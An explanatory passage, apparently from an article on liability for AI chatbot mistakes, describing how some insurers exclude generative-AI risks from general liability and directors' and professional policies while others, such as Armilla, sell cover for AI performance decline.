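Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, so the retailer's insurer may not pay the retailer's share. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one for general liability policies, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower version, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so a policy with this exclusion could still cover the burns.

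W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A retailer whose policy has this exclusion might not be covered for a claim that its AI assistant gave bad advice, even if an employee had approved the answer.

Because these exclusions are optional, two retailers with otherwise similar policies can have very different protection. Even without an AI exclusion, a general liability policy wouldn't normally cover a loss like Moffatt's, which involved neither injury nor property damage. The retailer would need professional liability insurance for that kind of loss, and usually a cyber policy for leaked data. It should check each policy for AI exclusions at renewal.

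Some insurers, by contrast, sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that pays for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy might pay for the resulting claims. It wouldn't necessarily cover mistakes the chatbot made while it was still 95% accurate.
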